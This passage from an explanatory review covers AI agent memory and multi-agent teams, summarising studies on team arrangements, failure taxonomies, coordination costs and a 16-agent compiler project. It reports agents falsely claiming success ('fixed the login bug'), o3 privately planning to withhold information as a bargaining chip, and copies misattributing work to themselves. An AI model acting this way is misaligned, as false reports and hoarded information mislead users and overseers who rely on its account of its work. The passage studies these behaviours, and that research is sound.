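But the same model still has to find the right note, fit it into its context and apply it sensibly. If it misjudges designs in general, a note about one bad design may not help with the next. Training, by contrast, can change how the model responds to a whole range of cases without it having to look anything up.

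In the study of chip programs, the specialized system AdaExplore started with a memory of learned skills and was ahead at first. Nguyen and colleagues' general coding agent, which used the same model but had no such memory, overtook it after about 31 steps. After 200 steps, the speedups were 2.09-fold for the general agent and 1.78-fold for AdaExplore. The stored skills seem to have helped mainly at the start, though this isn't a clean test of memory because the two systems also searched for solutions in different ways.

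Memory can also get worse as it grows. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which facts changed over time, and seven memory systems answered an average of only 27.9% of the questions correctly. Old sessions irrelevant to the current question can also make a system less reliable, well before it runs out of storage. Some developers therefore build in ways for the system to forget.

Some designs fall between keeping notes and retraining the model. SEAM, for example, leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small additional component to write advice for each new task. It continues to improve this component after release, using records of successful attempts.

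All these methods depend on knowing which attempts succeeded. Agents often report success when they have failed, so an agent that keeps its own notes may save a method that never worked. If it writes "fixed the login bug" after a patch that changed nothing, later sessions will start from that claim without the record that could have shown it was false.

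## Do several agents do better than one?

A single agent has one context window and does one thing at a time. Developers can instead divide a task among several agents, each with its own context window, so that they work in parallel and no agent has to keep the whole task in its context. Teams of agents have done far better than single agents on work that splits into separate parts, and far worse on work where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

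### How agents share a task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents each work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- A lead agent divides the task among helpers, checks what they send back and combines it. The helpers don't talk to one another.
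- Peers exchange messages in rounds of debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but its helpers can also send one another some messages.

One of their examples comes from financial research. Suppose a user asks how a planned merger will affect a company. A single agent searches the news, opens the company's official filings, and then works through further sources one at a time without covering enough of them. With a lead agent and three helpers, the work might go like this:

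1. The lead agent splits the question into three: what regulators and the press say, what the filings contain, and how the merger would change the company's operations.
2. Each helper receives one of these questions and searches for answers at the same time as the others.
3. Each helper sends the lead agent a short report. The lead agent sees the reports, but not the pages behind them.
4. The lead agent compares the reports, asks about any contradictions and writes the answer.

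The team gets through more material in the same number of rounds, but it loses information in the third step. If the helper that read the filings leaves out a footnote about debt, the lead agent can't tell from the report that something is missing. A single agent that had read the same filing would still have the footnote in its context.

### What happened in 260 comparisons

Kim and colleagues tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five arrangements on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. They kept the tools, the instructions and the total computing budget the same. The table shows a single agent's average score on five of the benchmarks, and how much higher or lower the teams scored.

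| Work | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent and helpers | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

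On financial analysis, a lead agent with helpers scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On Minecraft tasks, even the best team, the hybrid, scored 39.1% lower than a single agent. Across all six benchmarks, teams scored an average of 0.3% lower than single agents.

The Minecraft tasks show how a team can create unnecessary work. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In one team, the first helper researched the recipe, the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third crafted the wall. Only the third helper's work was necessary, and the messages between them used tokens that could have gone to reasoning.

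The fixed token budget makes this worse. A single agent averaged about 7 turns per task, a lead agent with helpers 28, and a hybrid team 44, so each turn in a team had to be much shorter. The losses might be smaller with a larger budget.

Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. Their own results include exceptions above and below that threshold. On office tasks, where a single agent already scored 62.9%, agents working as peers did slightly better. On terminal tasks, a single agent scored only 34.4%, but a lead agent with helpers did 19.2% worse.

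The statistics behind the rule are also weaker than the paper suggests. The rule depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which was no longer reliable after the researchers accounted for all their results coming from just six benchmarks. The effect of the single agent's score on its own remained reliable, but it mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. Trying a single agent first is still sensible, but 45% isn't a firm threshold.

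### More coordination, or just more information?

When a team of agents does better than a single agent, the gain may come from extra information rather than from how well the team works together. If the team read more documents or had a longer record to work from, the comparison can't show which of the two caused the gain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) takes up this objection, which other researchers had raised against most comparisons of agent teams.

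The gain on financial analysis may be partly of this kind, because the helpers searched three sets of sources while the single agent covered too few. This hardly matters to a user who wants a good answer, but a single agent told to search more widely, and given the budget to do so, might close some of the gap.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore gave every arrangement the same information. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the answers to 100 prediction-market questions, without web access, in five arrangements. No difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With only 100 questions, the study could have missed small differences, but it found no sign of a gain close to the 80.8% in financial analysis.

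### Do teams multiply errors?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for a lead agent with helpers. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent agents get 17 times as many tasks wrong. They are also hard to interpret, because the agents with the highest figure don't coordinate.

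The paper has a second measure that is easier to understand:

$$A = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}},$$

where $P$ is the share of tasks completed. In the paper's summary of the arrangements, a single agent completed 46.6% of tasks and independent agents 37.0%. The ratio is $0.630 / 0.534 \approx 1.18$, so the independent agents failed about 18% more often. A lead agent with helpers completed 46.3%, which gives a ratio of almost exactly 1.

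Both measures suggest that it helps to have an agent check the others' work before it goes into the answer. But the larger figures didn't predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often a team will fail.

### Fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read records of runs by teams of agents and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. They developed the categories on 150 runs, with high agreement between the human labellers, and then applied them to more than 1,600 runs from seven systems.

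| Group | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
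| Checking | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

These categories don't show that coordination causes most failures in teams, although later papers often cite the results as evidence that it does. A single agent can also repeat steps, ignore a requirement or stop before it has tested its work. Only the middle group is mainly about interactions between agents, and even that group includes drifting from the task, which an agent can do alone. To find out which failures the team caused, researchers would have to give the same tasks to a single agent and compare the results.

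The agents in each system Cemri and colleagues studied also share a workspace, which isn't always the case. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list of failures to agents that work for different people and keep their information private. One agent may never find out that another has the ability it needs, or may hand over part of a task and then not use the result.

### What it costs to split the information

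*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much coordination hinders agents. It takes 30 programming puzzles that one agent can solve and divides the information in each among a team of 2 to 100 agents. In one puzzle, each agent receives part of a list of numbers, and the team has to find the largest number in the whole list. The agents decide for themselves what to send and to whom.

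If $S_1$ is the success rate of a single agent that has all the information, and $S_k$ is the success rate of a team of $k$ agents, the coordination cost is

$$C_k = 1 - \frac{S_k}{S_1}.$$

If a single agent succeeds 80% of the time and a pair 60% of the time, the pair has lost 25% of the single agent's success rate. By this measure, pairs of agents running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B lost between 15% and 49%, depending on the type of puzzle. Teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the two harder types, in which agents need to pass results along a chain or exchange information with everyone else. These types weren't much harder for a single agent, whose success rate differed by only about 15 percentage points between the easiest type and the hardest.

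Liu and colleagues conclude that agents collect the information they need but fail to combine it. On the easiest puzzles, 88% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were close to correct, but only 62% were exactly right. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent that never heard from one of the others could also come close, for example by giving a total that leaves out one small number.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Collaboration Tax*. They tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes, family trees and timetables, and compared a single copy of each model that had the complete puzzle with two copies that had the information split between them. On average, the pairs scored about 28% lower. The weakest models lost about half their score, while the strongest lost much less. On puzzles about constraints, such as timetables, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro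 did slightly better than a single copy.

A single agent given both halves, without merging them first, kept 93% to 99% of its original score. These models can therefore combine two partial views fairly easily when working alone, and most of the loss comes from doing it through conversation.

### Four places where a conversation breaks down

Sun and colleagues describe four stages at which the pairs went wrong, with an example of each:

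| What the agents should do | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Base each claim on something one of them can see | An agent mixed up rows and columns and reported walls where there were none. Its partner noticed other wrong coordinates but accepted the walls |
| Ask for missing facts | Two agents with six clues each took turns announcing clues but never asked for one. They got 1 of 12 answers right |
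| Put both views together before answering | Two agents agreed on the first move through a maze and then stopped, without ever combining their maps |
| Work through the proposed answer again | An agent drew a combined map and then proposed a route through one of its walls. It ended the conversation before its partner could check |

A single agent could easily make the mistake in the last example too. In this case, a second agent was there to catch it but never got the chance. In two-thirds of the failed conversations, the pair went wrong at more than one stage.

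Adding four paragraphs to the instructions recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). The new paragraphs required agents to cite the source of every figure, ask at least one specific question early on, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and finish only after the other agent had redone the work. A reply such as "I agree" no longer counted as a check. The agents needed fewer turns than before but wrote more in total.

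The requirement to redo the work seems to matter most. Without it, the other three paragraphs recovered only about 10% of the loss, whereas removing the paragraph about combining information made hardly any difference. But these are small puzzles with exact answers, and Sun and colleagues haven't tested the fix on teams of more than two agents or on ordinary office work.

Neither set of puzzles shows whether a team is worth having. The researchers deliberately chose problems that one agent could handle, so splitting them could only add work. A team makes more sense when the material doesn't fit into one context window, or when different people own parts of it. The agents then still have to coordinate, but they can do something that a single agent can't do at all.

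### When agents don't help one another

A team can also fail because its members keep useful information to themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a game where agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten agents, all copies of one model, played for 20 rounds. At the start, each held a different share of 100 pieces of information, and each task required four pieces. A public list showed which agent held each piece. Agents could request pieces, send copies of them and hand in finished tasks as often as they liked, and they were told to maximise the whole group's revenue.

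The best strategy is to ask for whatever you need, send whatever others ask for, and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. A program that did this completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 16.9% as many, while the smaller o3-mini completed 50.4% as many.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made every useful request, and the agents only had to respond. In the other, the system answered every request, and the agents only had to ask and hand in their tasks. The table gives the results as percentages of the program's score.

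| Model | Normal game | Answers automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |

o3 clearly understood the game, since it did very well once it no longer had to answer requests itself. Its written reasoning points the same way. About 39% of its private notes included plans to withhold information or use it for bargaining, such as "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans, and nothing in the game called for bargaining.

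Yadav and colleagues draw the same conclusion about o3-mini, but the evidence is mixed. In the normal game o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, so it doesn't seem unwilling to help. But its score fell to about a third when the system made the requests automatically, which should have made the game easier. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests changed how it played. If so, that version of the game doesn't measure willingness alone.

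A small reward for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's score, to about half of the maximum. The same reward slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score, so what helps one model may not help another. Writing out the best strategy in the instructions raised o3's score by 83% and roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's. All eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how newer models would behave. Among the eight, general ability was almost uncorrelated with how well a model cooperated.

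### How large should a team be?

No single team size is best. When Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five agents under a lead agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in app development, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, though the total for the whole team kept rising as it grew.

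Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied much larger teams, of 8 to 512 agents, and recorded more than 1.5 million interactions. They counted how often agents delegated part of a task, revised a claim, contradicted one or merged several claims into one. Delegation and contradiction increased as teams grew, but merging didn't keep up. The larger teams therefore produced more partial results and disagreements that no agent brought together.

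Activity was also very uneven. Claims that received attention early attracted more later, and a small share of the agents did much of the work. These busy agents are the "elites" in the paper's title. They weren't necessarily better than the rest, since all the agents in a run used the same model.

Venkatesh and Cui then made the system request a merge whenever delegation and dispute got too far ahead of merging. This improved results most where the imbalance had been greatest, which supports their explanation. The finding also fits the smaller studies, in which pairs of agents did better when their instructions required them to combine and check what they knew.

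### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Teams look better in companies' reports of large projects. One project mentioned earlier as taking people weeks or months was a compiler for the programming language C. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a team of 16 copies of Claude had written one, with about 100,000 lines of code, in roughly two weeks for just under \$20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for three types of processor.

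The team had no lead agent. Each copy chose its next job, claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder, and merged its changes with the others' when it finished. This worked well while there were many separate tests to pass, because each could take a different one.

Running several agents in parallel stopped working when they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which was in effect one huge task. All of them ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. The researcher solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files. The agents' new compiler handled only the rest, chosen at random, so the agents could look for different bugs in different files.

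People therefore contributed a great deal without writing the compiler's code. They set the goal, built the tests and found a way to split up the work again when it could no longer be divided. Even so, the compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting up Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly.

Anthropic's result is consistent with the finding that teams often do worse than single agents, because Kim and colleagues gave both the same small budget, while Anthropic spent as much as the project needed. The result doesn't show that 16 agents were better than one, since Anthropic didn't report what a single agent could have done with the same money and more time. The clearest benefit of the team was probably speed.

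### Who did what, who knows what, who promised what

When several agents work on the same files, each has to distinguish its own effects from those of the user and the other agents. Suppose three agents are repairing the same program and the tests begin to pass. Each has changed something, so each could conclude that its own patch was responsible.

An agent can't rely on recognising its own writing to tell which changes it made. Models are poor at telling whether a single earlier turn is theirs, and identical copies all write in the same style, so even perfect recognition of that style wouldn't show which copy made a change. The agent needs a record of who made each one.

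The word "I" also becomes ambiguous. After the training on identity described earlier, models usually counted an identical deployment as themselves. Such a model might report "I fixed the login page" when another copy had done it. The report would be true by the model's own understanding of "I", but it would mislead a user who wanted to know which agent's work to check.

In a team, a sense of agency in the functional sense would therefore have to cover at least three things:

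- **Who did what.** An agent that finds a changed file needs to know whether to keep the change, correct it or ask its author.
- **Who knows what.** A helper that has read the filings must realise that the lead agent hasn't, and so include the footnote about debt.
- **Who promised what.** If one agent says that it will update the tests, the others will leave them alone. If it then loses that message through compaction, nobody updates them.

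Few studies test these abilities directly. The closest to a direct test is *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026), which covers the second ability. It turns failures from the records published by Cemri and colleagues into questions about what another agent knew or needed. In one case, an agent managing a Spotify account needed an access token, but the agent supervising it kept offering passwords. The model being tested sees the record up to the mistake and has to say what the supervisor should provide instead.

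Only 39 of the 242 runs labelled as misalignment between agents yielded a usable question. This suggests that the label covers many problems unrelated to what agents knew about one another, such as misusing a tool or breaking the rules for exchanging messages. However, some of the remaining records were too unclear to tell whether the failure was related to what agents knew about one another.

Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model on the 39 questions. The training settings were so weak that the model barely changed, and it got the same 2 of 28 test questions right as before, so we can't tell from this experiment whether such training works. The scoring was also crude, because it counted how many words an answer shared with the expected one.

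No study discussed here tests whether an agent can tell its own contribution to a shared result from another agent's, or whether it keeps track of promises. Wu and Xiao's study comes closest to testing the first. Their small networks reacted more strongly to a change in their own message than to one in their partner's, but they weren't language models and each had only one partner.

In related work, an outside reader, usually a language model, tries to find the agent responsible for a team's failure. Cemri and colleagues mention a dataset for this called Who&When. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), the task is hard because failed runs often finish without an error message, and different models that judge the same run disagree about the cause. An agent inside the team would have one advantage over an outside reader, because it could compare the result with what it had been trying to do. But it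 would also have less information, since it sees only its own context and whatever the others have sent it.

A harness can supply part of what is missing by saving each agent's changes under a separate name and keeping a list of who has agreed to do what, much as the agents that built the compiler claimed jobs in a shared folder. The list prevents two agents from starting the same job, but it can't show whose change made the tests pass. To find out, an agent would have to undo one change at a time and rerun the tests.
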